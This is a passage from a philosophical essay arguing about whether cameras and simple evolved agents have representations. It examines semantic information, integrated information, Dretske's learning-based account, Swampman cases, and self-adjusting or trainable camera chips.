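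The camera argument depends on the strongest claim, that only a system with goals can represent anything. This does not follow from the other two. Goals might fix the meaning of an animal's states while something else fixes meaning in other systems. The claim may also be circular. If having a goal means having an internal state that represents an outcome to bring about, a system would need a representation before it could have its first one. Ward (2026), in *Directive Representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Ward's answer is that the state has to bring about its outcome without being tied to one specific behaviour. A dog's thirst might qualify, since it can send the dog to a bowl, a puddle or its owner. But a goal of this kind is already a representation, so it can't be what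 makes representation possible. The strongest claim therefore requires a goal that a system can have without representing it, and survival is the obvious candidate.

### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this idea into a measure. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep itself in existence. The definition applies to any physical system, including a rock or a hurricane. Unlike most of the teleological theories, it doesn't depend on how the system came about.

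The calculation starts with a viability function, a number for how well the system still exists at some later time $\tau$. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative entropy of the system's state at that time:

$$V = -H(X_\tau)$$

They reason that very few arrangements of an organism's matter are alive. By an estimate they cite, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements for every living one. A system that could be in almost any state by time $\tau$ is therefore almost certainly dead. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and they note that a rhinoceros and a human both have it. They also allow a simpler function, the probability that the system is in a state that lets it keep itself going.

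The next step is to scramble the correlation between the system and its environment and see how its viability changes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's best example is a population of birds that have hidden food and remember where. Moving each bird to a random forest leaves its memory intact, but the memory no longer matches the hiding places, so more birds starve within a year. Moving rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble, and moving a hurricane to a different stretch of warm sea hardly affects whether it lasts the next hour. The information therefore helps the birds survive but has almost no such value for the rocks and hurricanes.

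Complete scrambling can show that information matters, but it can't show which information. For that, a researcher scrambles only part of the correlation. Let $X$ be the system's initial state and $E$ the environment's. A function $\phi$ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and the system's state is then allowed to depend only on the group:

$$\hat p(x|e) = p(x|\phi(e))$$

The amount of semantic information is the least information that any such grouping can leave without changing the system's viability:

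$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min_{\phi}\, I(X;\phi(E)) \quad\text{such that}\quad V_\phi = V$$

Suppose a forager's food is on the left or the right and is red or green, with all four combinations equally likely. The forager starts out knowing both the side and the color, which is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of information. It has time to try only one side and starves if it picks the wrong one. Let viability be its chance of survival.

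| What the forager still knows | Information left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| side and colour | 2 bits | 1 |
| side only | 1 bit | 1 |
| colour only | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| neither | 0 bits | 1/2 |

Any grouping that mixes a left-hand case with a right-hand one lowers the forager's chance of survival. The grouping that keeps the least information without lowering that chance keeps only the side, so 1 of the forager's 2 bits of information is semantic. The content of the forager's state is whatever the state still indicates under that grouping. A state that went with red food on the left now indicates food on the left, equally likely to be red or green.

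Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulated food-seeker has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information about which of five places in a row holds food. It starts in the middle and can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. The useful grouping treats those three as one, which gives probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of about 1.37 bits.

The measure also helps with the frog. The cell that fires at flies and pellets shared 0.72 bits with fly-or-pellet and only 0.27 with flies, which made it look like a detector of both. Suppose the frog's survival depends only on catching flies, and snapping at anything else does it no harm. The grouping that keeps the least information without reducing survival then puts pellets together with empty water, and it leaves exactly the 0.27 bits about flies. Survival thus picks out flies from among the cell's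 correlations, which correlation alone could not do. But the resulting content is a probability distribution in which the firing cell indicates a fly with probability one half, so a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't contradicted it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation occurs when information has a negative value for survival, as in a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. Similarly, if a forager always went to the wrong side, scrambling its information would raise its chance of survival from zero to one half. Yet they describe the bacterium as sensing where the food is, so its mistake seems to lie in what it does with the information. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, constructed pairs of controllers with identical information profiles and opposite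 outcomes. They conclude that successful regulation of the kind they study requires information, but that the amount of information doesn't measure agency. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) extends the viability approach to the computation that turns an agent's information into an action, which is where the forager goes wrong.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure for individual states handles ordinary errors better. If a forager misjudges the side one time in ten, each misjudgement scores $\log_2(0.1/0.5) \approx -2.32$ bits.

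### Discarded cameras and chess players

For a camera, scrambling could mean swapping the memory cards of a thousand cameras at random. A year later, as many cameras would still work as if the cards had not been swapped. The cameras' viability doesn't depend on the match between the pictures and the streets photographed, so the pictures contain zero semantic information, although each card holds many millions of bits. This measure improves on $R$, which gives a full memory card a high score once the lens cap is on. The autofocus also scores zero, because measuring distance doesn't help the camera last.

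Some cameras switch themselves off when their electronics overheat. If someone leaves such a camera filming in a hot car, its temperature reading may save it from damage. The camera then has a little semantic information about heat, but none about what it is filming.

Whether pictures give a camera any semantic information also depends on how people treat the camera. Suppose a camera photographs a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and its owner destroys the camera if the picture is wrong. An accurate camera is certain to survive, while one with scrambled pictures survives half the time. These figures match the forager's, so the camera has 1 bit of semantic information about the lamp. Any detail the owner doesn't check is as meaningless for the camera as the colour of the food was for the forager.

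Information can help a system survive even when somebody else acts on it. A baby that cries when the room gets cold stays warm only because a parent brings a blanket. One could object that the owner is using the information, not the camera, but excluding information on that basis would also exclude the baby's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert briefly consider information that flows from a system to its environment and suggest treating it as a separate kind. Their example is a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. The person survives because of what the device measures about them, much as the camera survives because of what its owner sees.

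The baby and the camera differ more clearly in how they are maintained. *A Matter of Time* (2026) allows that a nonliving system could be an agent if, among other things, its organisation regenerated itself from within and it had norms of viability. A baby depends on others for food, but its body continually rebuilds itself from that food, and a camera does nothing comparable. Requiring self-regeneration would exclude the discarded camera, but also the block-catching agents, whose controllers don't rebuild themselves and survive into the next generation only because a program copies them. Marstaller and colleagues would have to give up their own examples of representation to adopt this condition.

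Chess raises the opposite difficulty. An amateur sees that her bishop is under attack. Scrambling that information might make her lose the game, but it wouldn't change her chance of being alive next year, so her semantic information about the bishop is zero. A professional lives on prize money, so the same kind of thought might slightly affect her survival over 20 years, but it would be strange if only the professional could think about her bishop.

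Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't offer their measure as a theory of thought, and they explicitly set aside the question of internal representations. The chess player is a problem for anyone who uses survival to defend the claim that only systems with goals can represent. Her goal is to win, but she represents that goal, so using it to explain representation is circular. A defender could reply that her thought draws on vision and memory, which do help people survive. That seems reasonable, but it explains her thought by what such capacities are generally for, as teleological theories do, rather than by what this information does for her now. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that large language models have content of their own without bodily contact with the world. If they are right, a system can represent without having a body to keep alive.

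It is also unclear whether survival is the system's own goal. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, describe viability as "endogenously defined", but Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend this choice by arguing that almost any other goal requires a system to keep existing, and they hope that someone can eventually derive the function from the system's own dynamics. Until then, even a rock has a viability, though nobody thinks it is trying to survive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals in a model's internal states.

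### Other goals and other systems

One response to cases like the chess player is to drop survival. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, notes that the Buddha's teachings changed the world without obviously affecting how long he or his descendants survived. Bartlett therefore counts any effect on the future. If $p$ is the distribution of a system's possible future states, $\hat p$ is the distribution after scrambling, and $n$ is the number of bits scrambled, the measure is

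$$\chi = \frac{D_{JS}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}{n}$$

where the divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 bit if they don't overlap. The chess player's thought now counts, because it changes the game. Unfortunately, so does almost everything in a camera. Change one bit of a stored picture and put the card in a drawer. A year later the card still differs in that bit, so the two distributions don't overlap and $\chi = 1$, the same as if the bit had decided a war. A researcher can avoid this by counting only some parts of the future, but has to decide which parts matter.

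*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) keeps Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework but widens the definition to cover information that a system needs "to achieve its goal or maintain its existence". This is sensible for a drug delivery system, since engineers know what they want it to do. But the wider definition also allows goals that people assign from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert had set out to avoid, and under it the distance measured by a camera's autofocus is semantic information.

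Work on survival itself has produced more definite results. The foragers that Sowinski and colleagues simulated burn fuel as they move, detect food within a distance $R_d$ and can collect it within a smaller distance $r$. The researchers made the sensor point in a direction that was wrong by a random angle of up to $180\eta$ degrees, where $\eta$ runs from 0 to 1. Each detection then provides $\log_2(1/\eta)$ bits about where the food is. They ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels and found that expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached

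$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R_d}$$

after which it fell steeply. If a forager can detect food ten times as far away as it can reach, this happens when the error can exceed about 5.7 degrees, because the forager then starts to miss. It needs about 5 bits per detection, and greater precision is almost useless to it. The threshold was the same for four different ways of searching.

Bacteria seem similar in this respect. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) describes a talk in which Maurizio Magarini reported that bacteria following chemical gradients did not need the most mutual information with their environment to survive best. This fits the modest claim that a system's goals select which features it keeps, because most of the information available to it would be of little use.

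In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues argue that using semantic information distinguishes living things from most other systems, and they discuss testing this in the laboratory with synthetic cells. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the framework to a model of life on a planet but omits the crucial scrambling step, without which the method cannot distinguish the bird that remembers its food from the rock in its field. It therefore describes only how life and planet correlate.

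### Two networks with the same score

One can ask what a system has to be like for any goal to matter to it, instead of choosing a goal. Albantakis approaches this question through evolved agents that had to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced agents with perfect scores, and in six of the 13 the networks had feedback connections. Albantakis compares a perfect-scoring network in which signals run only forward, from the sensors through the internal nodes to the motors, with another in which two internal nodes also affect each other.

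To compare the two networks, Albantakis uses a quantity from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness. A node's state narrows down what its inputs could have been and what its outputs can become. To calculate the integrated information, $\Phi$, of a group of nodes, one divides the group in every possible way and measures how much of this mutual constraint each division destroys. $\Phi$ is the loss from the least damaging division. In a network that runs only forward, at least one part of any group is unaffected by the rest, so $\Phi = 0$ and any boundary around the group is arbitrary. The two nodes that affect each other have a $\Phi$ above zero. Albantakis concludes that they form an entity with its own boundary, and that the first network is only "a cascade of switches".

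Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure might not separate these networks, because if a program deletes agents that fail, information about a block's width could be equally valuable to both. Albantakis says only that the integrated network meets one requirement for having goals, not that it has them. Its two nodes could at best distinguish "this way" from "that way" and "same" from "different", which is far from wanting to catch something.

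Integration can't determine what the goal is, either. The motors in these agents send nothing back to the internal nodes, so swapping the wires to the left and right motors wouldn't change how the two nodes constrain each other, but the agent would move away from blocks it used to catch. Integration is also common on a small scale. A common type of memory cell in computer chips contains two inverters that set each other's state, and a camera's processor may contain millions of these cells. The camera as a whole could still fail the test, even though it has parts that constrain each other.

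Albantakis accepts that a network without feedback could in principle solve any task if it had enough nodes and time, but feedback is more efficient when nodes are limited. In a harder version of the task, in which agents had to catch blocks three or six squares wide and avoid those four or five wide, the evolved networks had higher $\Phi$. Animals may therefore have integrated brains because integration is a more efficient way to do what they have to do, whether or not goals require it.

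### Photodiodes and unseen faces

Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed integrated information theory, uses the example of a camera whose sensor chip has a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, so a single picture rules out an enormous number of alternatives. But each photodiode responds only to its own patch of light. If someone cut the chip into a million separate photodiodes and kept each in its place, together they would register the same picture. Because cutting the chip loses no information, the chip as a whole has no integrated information and, according to the theory, no experience of the picture.

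The neuroscientist Victor Lamme considers a more capable camera, one that finds faces, names them and waits until everybody smiles. In a 2014 talk, described in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Why Do People, But Not Cameras, Consciously See?* (2014), he argued that the parts of such a camera work independently, whereas conscious vision requires them to interact. In a 2012 experiment, he and his colleagues showed a pattern of lines to each of a person's eyes. The two patterns combined into either a visible face or a uniform texture that hid it. A brain region that specialises in faces responded in both cases, but when people saw the face, the response lasted longer and the region interacted much more with other visual areas. Lamme added that the pathways behind this interaction are also involved in learning, and that a camera "does not learn from the images it takes".

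That remark is close to premise 3, but Lamme is explaining why a camera isn't conscious. His experiment illustrates why content is a separate question. The face region responded to faces that people didn't see. If its activity is about a face when the person sees one, there is no obvious reason why it should lose that content when the person doesn't see the face but the region still responds. A lack of integration might therefore explain why the camera isn't conscious without showing that its states are about nothing. Similarly, wiring together the photodiodes in Tononi's chip could give it integrated information, but it would still be unclear whether a given photodiode was about the light, the cab or neither. Albantakis would resist separating the two questions so sharply, because she suggests that a state's meaning for an entity may consist in how the entity's parts constrain one another.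 The evolved networks don't test this possibility.

### Goals that fit together

Some theorists attribute goals to a system because of how it behaves, while others look for real internal states that represent goals and help select actions. Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that the second group has overlooked the requirement that these states fit together. Theorists who start from behaviour already require coherence, because they can attribute goals only where the behaviour forms a fairly coherent pattern, whereas identifying internal states one at a time does not guarantee that they fit together.

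Shea's example is someone at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. Eating everything would satisfy the first desire but frustrate the second, so the person has to weigh them. If the weighting changed from minute to minute, each action would undo the last, and the person would achieve neither goal, however well they planned each step. An agent therefore needs mechanisms that keep its goals in a fairly stable balance. For Shea this is a matter of degree, and humans are often incoherent too. More complex systems need better mechanisms because they have more ways to undermine their own goals.

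A modern camera has a simple version of the problem. In dim light, a long exposure blurs a moving cab, while a short one makes the picture dark or grainy. An automatic camera balances these two problems, usually by rules its engineers fixed in advance. By Shea's standard this is a very limited mechanism for coherence, and few people would call the camera an agent because of it.

Shea's requirement, however, applies only to agents. His theory of content, which implies that an autofocus represents something about distance, doesn't require a system to weigh one outcome against others. The autofocus could therefore represent this even if the camera has no goals of its own in any richer sense. To exclude the autofocus, a defender of premise 4 would have to show that representation requires agency. Shea's requirement can't show that, because it concerns what agents need in addition to their representations.

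## Is learning necessary?

Premise 4 cannot exclude the autofocus, but premise 3 might, because a camera can have a designed job and still learn nothing from doing it. According to Marstaller and colleagues, taking a picture does not teach the camera anything about its environment "that will affect its future state". They put "learned" in quotation marks but don't define it, and it could mean at least three things.

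### What an ordinary camera fails to do

On its weakest reading, the premise is that taking a picture leaves no lasting change in the camera. This is false of any camera with a memory card, because the file stays on the card, the picture counter goes up by one, and there is less room for later pictures. How much room is left also depends a little on the scene, since a picture of a leafy tree usually takes up more space than one of a blank wall. One can reply that filling up a card is not learning, but then the premise needs a stronger reading.

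A more natural reading is that the camera doesn't learn from feedback, meaning that the results of its past actions don't change how it responds later. This is true of an ordinary camera. If its light meter makes a snowy street come out grey, it will make the same mistake on the next one.

The premise could also mean that the camera has no history of selection that fitted it to its surroundings. But camera makers test designs and drop the ones that take bad pictures, so only a camera that came together by accident would have no such history.

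The feedback reading fits the words best, but it is a problem for the paper because the paper's agents get no feedback. A genome fixes each block-catching agent's gates, and the program alters genomes only after copying them, when every number has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing. An agent therefore faces all 80 blocks with the same gates. The program calculates the agent's score afterwards, and the agent receives no signal about whether it caught anything. An agent that misses a small block will miss it again whenever the program repeats that trial from the same starting state. The agent does store recent sensor readings, and Marstaller and colleagues describe its representations as building up in this way, but this storage does not involve feedback.

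| System | Keeps a trace of what it sensed | Feedback has changed how it responds | Selection or design shaped it beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary digital camera | yes | no | yes, through its makers |
| evolved block-catching agent | yes, while the block falls | no | yes |
| rat trained to press a bar | yes | yes | yes |

Premise 3 gives the same result for the camera and the agent on all three readings, so it cannot show that one has representations and the other lacks them. Marstaller and colleagues say that representations can change "during the lifetime or over the course of evolution", which suggests that they would accept selection as a substitute for learning. Premise 3 would then not rule out their agents, but it would not rule out the camera either.

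### Learning as the source of content

Dretske gave learning a more specific role, which was to explain how a state can be false even though information, as he defined it, is always true. His summary of his 1981 book starts with maps. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use blue to carry the information that there is water. A particular blue patch still means water if the mapmaker made a mistake and there is no lake. The type of symbol gets its meaning from its function, which a single instance can fail to perform. Dretske thought that learning could give structures in the brain such functions without anyone assigning them.

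Dretske's example is a child learning what a bird is. A teacher shows the child birds and other things and tells her which are birds, until she can pick them out by herself. Dretske says that how this happens is a miracle as far as he is concerned. Some structure in her head now responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so she has a false belief.

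Dretske also considers why the child who learns about water hasn't learned about oxygen instead, given that every sample of water contains oxygen atoms. He answers that one can test her with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. She won't call them water, so she was never responding to the oxygen.

This test seems to undermine the bird example. If the child's response to rust shows what her concept of water covers, then her response to the aeroplane should show that her other concept covers both birds and aeroplanes, and she has made no mistake. Fodor raised a related objection, that nothing important happens on the last day of training. The child would have called a distant aeroplane a bird on that day too, if one had flown past. Dretske can reasonably reply that the teacher would have corrected her, but then the standard comes from the teacher's concept of a bird, and the theory has to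 explain where the teacher got it.

Dretske's 1988 account doesn't need a teacher. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain it by distinguishing what triggers an event from what structured the system so that the trigger would have that effect. Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm afternoon because the heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. This explains why the door opened just then, but not why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wants to let the dog out in warm weather.

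Dretske claimed that conditioning does for an animal what the friend did for the door. When the rat learned to press a bar while a light was on, food strengthened the link between one internal state and the paw's movement, because that state indicated the light. This explains why a trained rat presses the bar and its untrained twin does not. A description of the nerve impulses in one press would leave out that explanation.

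Learning also plays a part in Dretske's answer to the puzzle of whether a magnetic bacterium's state is about a distant condition or only about the cue that indicates it. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, adds a light sensor to one of these bacteria, so that either a magnetic cue or a bright light can make it swim down. Neither cue is then necessary, and both indicate harmful water. The state could still be described as being about "field or light", but that list keeps growing if the creature can learn to use further cues, whereas the content of a concept is supposed to stay the same. Dretske concludes that the state must be about the condition behind the cues, and Richardson infers that any living thing with meaningful states must be able to learn.

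The inference seems too strong, because natural selection can also add cues, though it takes generations. If a lineage of bacteria first relied on the magnetic field and later also used light, its cues would have changed while the danger stayed the same, without any bacterium learning. The argument also assumes that content stays constant, which someone could plausibly deny for bacteria.

### What conditioning recruits

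The 1988 account makes claims about nerve cells that biology could refute. It would be wrong if the brain had no separate states that indicate things, or if conditioning did not work by connecting such states to movements. Lockery and Stich checked the account against the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons run from the siphon to the motor neurons that move the gill, and each responds to touch in one area. If experimenters repeatedly activate one of these neurons together with a shock to the tail, its connection to the motor neurons gets stronger, while the connection of a neuron they activate without the shock does not.

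This is close to what Dretske had supposed, except that the connections exist before training starts. If recruitment meant connecting two previously unlinked parts, conditioning in *Aplysia* would not be recruitment. Lockery and Stich do not think this matters, because Dretske needs only that what each neuron indicated explains why one's connection grew and another's did not. I think they are right about that, but the untrained slug already withdrew its gill when its siphon was touched. If the neuron represents a touch only after training, then before training it must have helped control the gill without representing the touch, even though it was responding to the same touch and helping to cause the same movement.

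Their main objection is about what the recruited state represents. Suppose food follows only half of the rat's presses while the light is on. Only the flashes that came with food strengthened the link, so Dretske's formula seems to imply that the state represents only those flashes. Lockery and Stich think it is obvious that the rat has learned about the light, including the flashes that bring no food, because it goes on pressing when no food comes. If the state instead represents everything that sets it off, the rat can never be wrong.

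Dretske could answer the first half of this. If food follows a flash only half the time, a state that occurs at every flash doesn't indicate that food is coming, so it cannot acquire the function of indicating that. But this answer relies on a strict notion of indication, and that strictness causes problems elsewhere. Cases where some mistakes do much more harm than others give some support to Godfrey-Smith's doubts about combining correlation with function.

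Say a rabbit has a state that comes on when it hears a certain rustle. A fox is nearby on 2 per cent of the occasions when the rabbit is listening. The state comes on in 95 per cent of those cases, and in 10 per cent of the cases without a fox. The chance that there is a fox when the state is on is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.019}{0.117} \approx 0.16$$

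About five alarms in six are false. But if the rabbit loses one unit of energy by running away and 100 by staying near a fox, it should run whenever the chance of a fox is above 1 per cent. Both learning and natural selection would favour letting this state control the rabbit's legs. We would naturally say that the state warns of foxes and is usually wrong. On the strict notion of indication, it doesn't indicate foxes, so it could not have been recruited because it indicated them. Dretske can relax the notion so that a state indicates whatever it makes more likely, but then the rat's state does indicate food, and the objection from Lockery and Stich applies again.

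### Recognition without lessons

Some animals seem to recognise things on their first encounter. The neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed toads small moving bars. A toad turns towards a bar that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and mostly ignores the same bar when it stands upright and moves sideways. Young toads make this distinction soon after they stop being tadpoles, before they have had much experience with worms.

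Human newborns can do something similar with size. In 1990 Alan Slater and his colleagues showed babies about two days old a single cube at several distances, so that the size of its image kept changing. Then they showed the babies this cube and one of a different size, at distances that made the two images the same size. The babies looked longer at the new cube, so they had noticed its real size. This is the constancy that Burge takes as the mark of perception, and the babies seem unlikely to have had feedback about the sizes of cubes in two days spent mostly asleep.

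*How not to identify innate behaviors* describes an experiment that the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed to find out what an animal knows without learning. A researcher raises a male stickleback without letting it see another male's red belly, then shows it a red-bellied rival or a dummy. If the fish attacks in the usual way, Lorenz concludes that it already had information about its rivals. If it does not attack, the result is inconclusive, because the upbringing may have deprived the fish of something else it needed to develop normally.

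Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 to calling such behaviour innate. As *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* reports, he accepted that inexperienced animals behave in ways typical of their species, but pointed out that the behaviour exists only because each individual has developed. This is a good objection to the idea that behaviour is already complete in the genes. It gives little support to premise 3, because growing a visual system is not the same as learning what a rival looks like from the results of one's own behaviour.

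Dretske allowed for these cases in 1981, when he wrote that nothing of cognitive significance happens until the right structures have developed, "or unless we come into this world with them preformed". The exception is sensible, but it means that learning is only one way for a structure to acquire its function. If a toad can be born with such a structure, a camera can't fail to represent merely because its structure was built in at the factory rather than learned.

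Millikan thinks natural selection is enough for representation, without learning, because what matters is how the consumers of a state came to benefit from it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) reports that Millikan and Neander go further and hold that learning itself depends on selection. On their view, an animal has to start with some states that already have a function, such as representing edges, or it would have nothing to learn from. A creature without ancestors could change in all the ways a learner does, but Neander says it would only "replica-learn".

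Shea's account of what each of the two processes contributes seems more plausible. Babies look at faces from birth, which lets them learn the patterns that distinguish one person from another. Suppose a baby comes to track a particular person without any reward for doing so. The new state then gets its function from evolution, which produced a mechanism for recognising people by their faces. Classical conditioning is much more general. Evolution gave it at most the function of tracking something useful, which is too vague to determine what a given association is about. The association gets a more specific function if the baby uses it and the results reinforce the behaviour. If a child learns to clap because it makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of producing that smile, whatever its evolved function, if any.

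Natural selection can therefore give content to a toad's first sight of a worm, while learning lets people think about things their ancestors never met. If so, learning within a lifetime explains how a system can represent new things, but a system that has learned nothing may still represent something.

### Swampman

Someone could accept this and still hold that a system needs a history of selection or learning. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that tests the idea. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, its molecules form an exact duplicate of Davidson. This "Swampman" walks out, greets Davidson's friends and seems to remember his house. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Davidson accepted that its states would not be about anything, but many philosophers find that incredible and count it against any theory that implies it.

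Lalor sets out the argument for this result. Content requires a standard for getting things right, and no such standard applies to something that came about by chance, so Swampman has no content. He supports the second step with the example of a heart attack. If a clot blocks one of Lalor's arteries, something is wrong with him, because his heart is supposed to pump blood. If a duplicate of him forms at that moment, it has the same clot, but nothing has gone wrong in the duplicate because none of its parts are supposed to do anything.

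*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes Dretske's reply, in which a whirlwind assembles a molecular duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge moves with the petrol level, but nobody put the gauge there and it has no function, so Dretske expects people to agree that it doesn't represent the petrol. He then asks them to say the same of Swampman. The example is persuasive about gauges, perhaps because everyone already thinks that what a gauge represents depends on the people who make and read it. It extends to brains only if evolution and learning do for a brain what engineers do for a gauge, which is the claim Swampman was supposed to test.

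*Teleosemantics and Swampman* tries to make the result easier to accept by comparing the brain to a machine that makes a mould of an object and produces a small plastic copy. The copy of a hat is a model of that hat because the hat was its template and the machine is there to copy shapes. If the machine malfunctions and produces a lump that looks like Elvis, the lump is not a model of Elvis. Nothing served as a template for Swampman's states, so what looks like his memory of Davidson's house is only a structure that happens to match the house. He can use it to find the kitchen, as a hiker could use a rock that happened to match the layout of the terrain. If Davidson and Swampman both woke up on a planet slightly different from Earth, one could say which of Davidson's judgements were false, but there would be no reason to say that Swampman had a poor picture of that planet rather than a good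 picture of some other one.

By this standard, a camera does better than Swampman. A picture of a cab has a template, the cab, and the camera's function is to copy patterns of light, so the camera has the right kind of history. But a footnote in the same paper adds that a model must also have appropriate uses, and an ordinary camera does not meet that requirement.

Shea replies by imagining two systems that came about by chance and have no past. Catcher reliably reaches out and catches moving objects, while Misser just as reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. Suppose a random event makes Catcher behave exactly like Misser. We could say that it now fails at catching or that it now succeeds at something else, and nothing about its present state settles which description is right. Since representations are meant to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, there is nothing yet for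 them to explain.

But Shea's theory requires only a short history. Once Catcher has caught a few objects and the results have shaped its behaviour, catching is its function, and a later change that makes it miss would be a failure. He also limits his theory to simpler systems and allows that Swampman's conscious thoughts might have content from the start. Lalor thinks that content can come even faster. If Swampman follows a buzzing fly with his eyes while trying to brush it away, the states that control his hand are about the fly within moments. In his view, these states need some actual contact that ties them to one environment.

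Shea's position seems the best of these, because it explains why history should matter at all. On his view, very recent history is enough, so a system doesn't need ancestors. But unless somebody designed the system for the task, its own results must affect whether it keeps behaving, or existing, as it does. An ordinary camera was designed for its task, but its results have no such effect.

Under the definition of representation that Marstaller and colleagues measure with $R$, however, a network can represent without having adapted to anything. A chance duplicate of an evolved agent would have the same gates, behave in the same way and get the same score once someone recorded its activity. Marstaller and colleagues also measured $R$ in 100,000 random controllers of each kind to find out how much these networks represent "by chance". Premise 3's reason for denying that the camera has representations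 is therefore not part of their definition.

### Cameras that adapt

Many real cameras adjust themselves, and engineers have built some that learn. Contrast-based autofocus moves the lens slightly, checks whether the image has become sharper, and then continues or reverses. Premise 1 doesn't describe this process, which reduces the whole image to one measure of sharpness. Premise 2 fails too, because the next movement depends on how the current image compares with the previous one. Premise 3 still holds if it is about learning, because after the lens has overshot ten times, the camera searches the same way the eleventh time. Premise 4 holds only if "goals of the system" excludes goals that come from a designer.

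Some autofocus systems go a step further. In many single-lens reflex cameras a separate sensor measures the distance, and if it is slightly out of line every picture will be sharpest a little behind the subject. Nikon's D500, from 2016, can help to correct this. The photographer first focuses with the main image sensor, which judges sharpness directly, and then tells the camera to store the difference $c$ between the two results. From then on the camera uses

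$$z_{\text{used}} = z_{\text{measured}} + c$$

So a past error changes how the camera responds to later scenes, and premise 3 is false of it in the feedback sense. The camera has arguably learned about its own parts and not about its environment, but the same could be said of people who put on prism goggles, who miss what they reach for until they learn how their eyes now relate to their hands. The correction makes the autofocus more accurate about distance. If the autofocus represented nothing before, it would be odd if storing one number made it start representing.

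In 2020 Lukas Mennel and colleagues in Vienna built a camera chip that is itself a neural network. It has nine pixels in a square, and each pixel contains three light detectors whose sensitivity a voltage can raise, lower or reverse. The chip adds the currents from matching detectors across the pixels, so it has three outputs:

$$I_m = \sum_{n=1}^{9} w_{mn} P_n, \qquad m = 1, 2, 3$$

where $P_n$ is the light on pixel $n$ and $w_{mn}$ the sensitivity of its $m$-th detector. The team projected rough versions of the letters n, v and z onto the chip, with random noise added. A computer compared the outputs with the right answers and adjusted the voltages until each letter produced its own pattern of output. After that the chip could classify a letter in well under a millionth of a second, because the detectors do the calculation as they respond to the light.

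Premise 1 fails completely for this chip. With nine brightness values and three outputs, there are at least six independent ways to change the light slightly without affecting any output. Premise 2 is half true. Once training is over, the present light determines the outputs, apart from noise, so $R$ is zero. But the chip does extract something, since its outputs indicate which letter it was shown and lose most of the other information. Premise 3 is false during training, when every error affects how the chip will respond, and true once the team stops adjusting the voltages. Premise 4 is false if a designed function counts.

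The chip comes close to meeting Dretske's 1981 conditions. It discards what distinguishes one n from another, and it acquired this ability through training with feedback. If an x is projected onto it, one of the three outputs will probably still be the strongest, much as the child called the aeroplane a bird. The chip lacks what Dretske called "a hand on the steering wheel", since its outputs do not control anything. An engineer could change that by connecting the outputs to an arm that sorts cards into trays. The detectors would then move the arm as they do because of what they indicate about the letters, which is roughly what Dretske required in 1988. Anyone who denies that this card sorter has representations therefore needs a reason other than a lack of learning.

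Once a chip like this works, a manufacturer can write the same voltages into a million copies, none of which has learned anything. The copies can tell an n from a v because an earlier chip acquired that ability through training, much as a young toad can recognize worms because its ancestors fed on them. Their ability is therefore no accident, unlike Swampman's. It would be strange to say that the first chip represents letters and the copies do not.

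Phones already work in this way. At its longest zoom settings, Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, runs the picture through a generative model, a neural network that has been through training on other images and produces plausible detail. Suppose that a distant house number is so blurred that it could be a 3, with a probability of 0.6, or an 8, with a probability of 0.4. A model trained only to keep the average squared error of each pixel small would mix the two, and where an 8 has ink and a 3 does not it would put a grey at 40 per cent strength. A generative model is more likely to draw one sharp digit. If it draws each digit as often as that digit is correct, it will be right with probability

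$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

which is worse than always choosing the 3, but the picture looks like a photograph of a real number.

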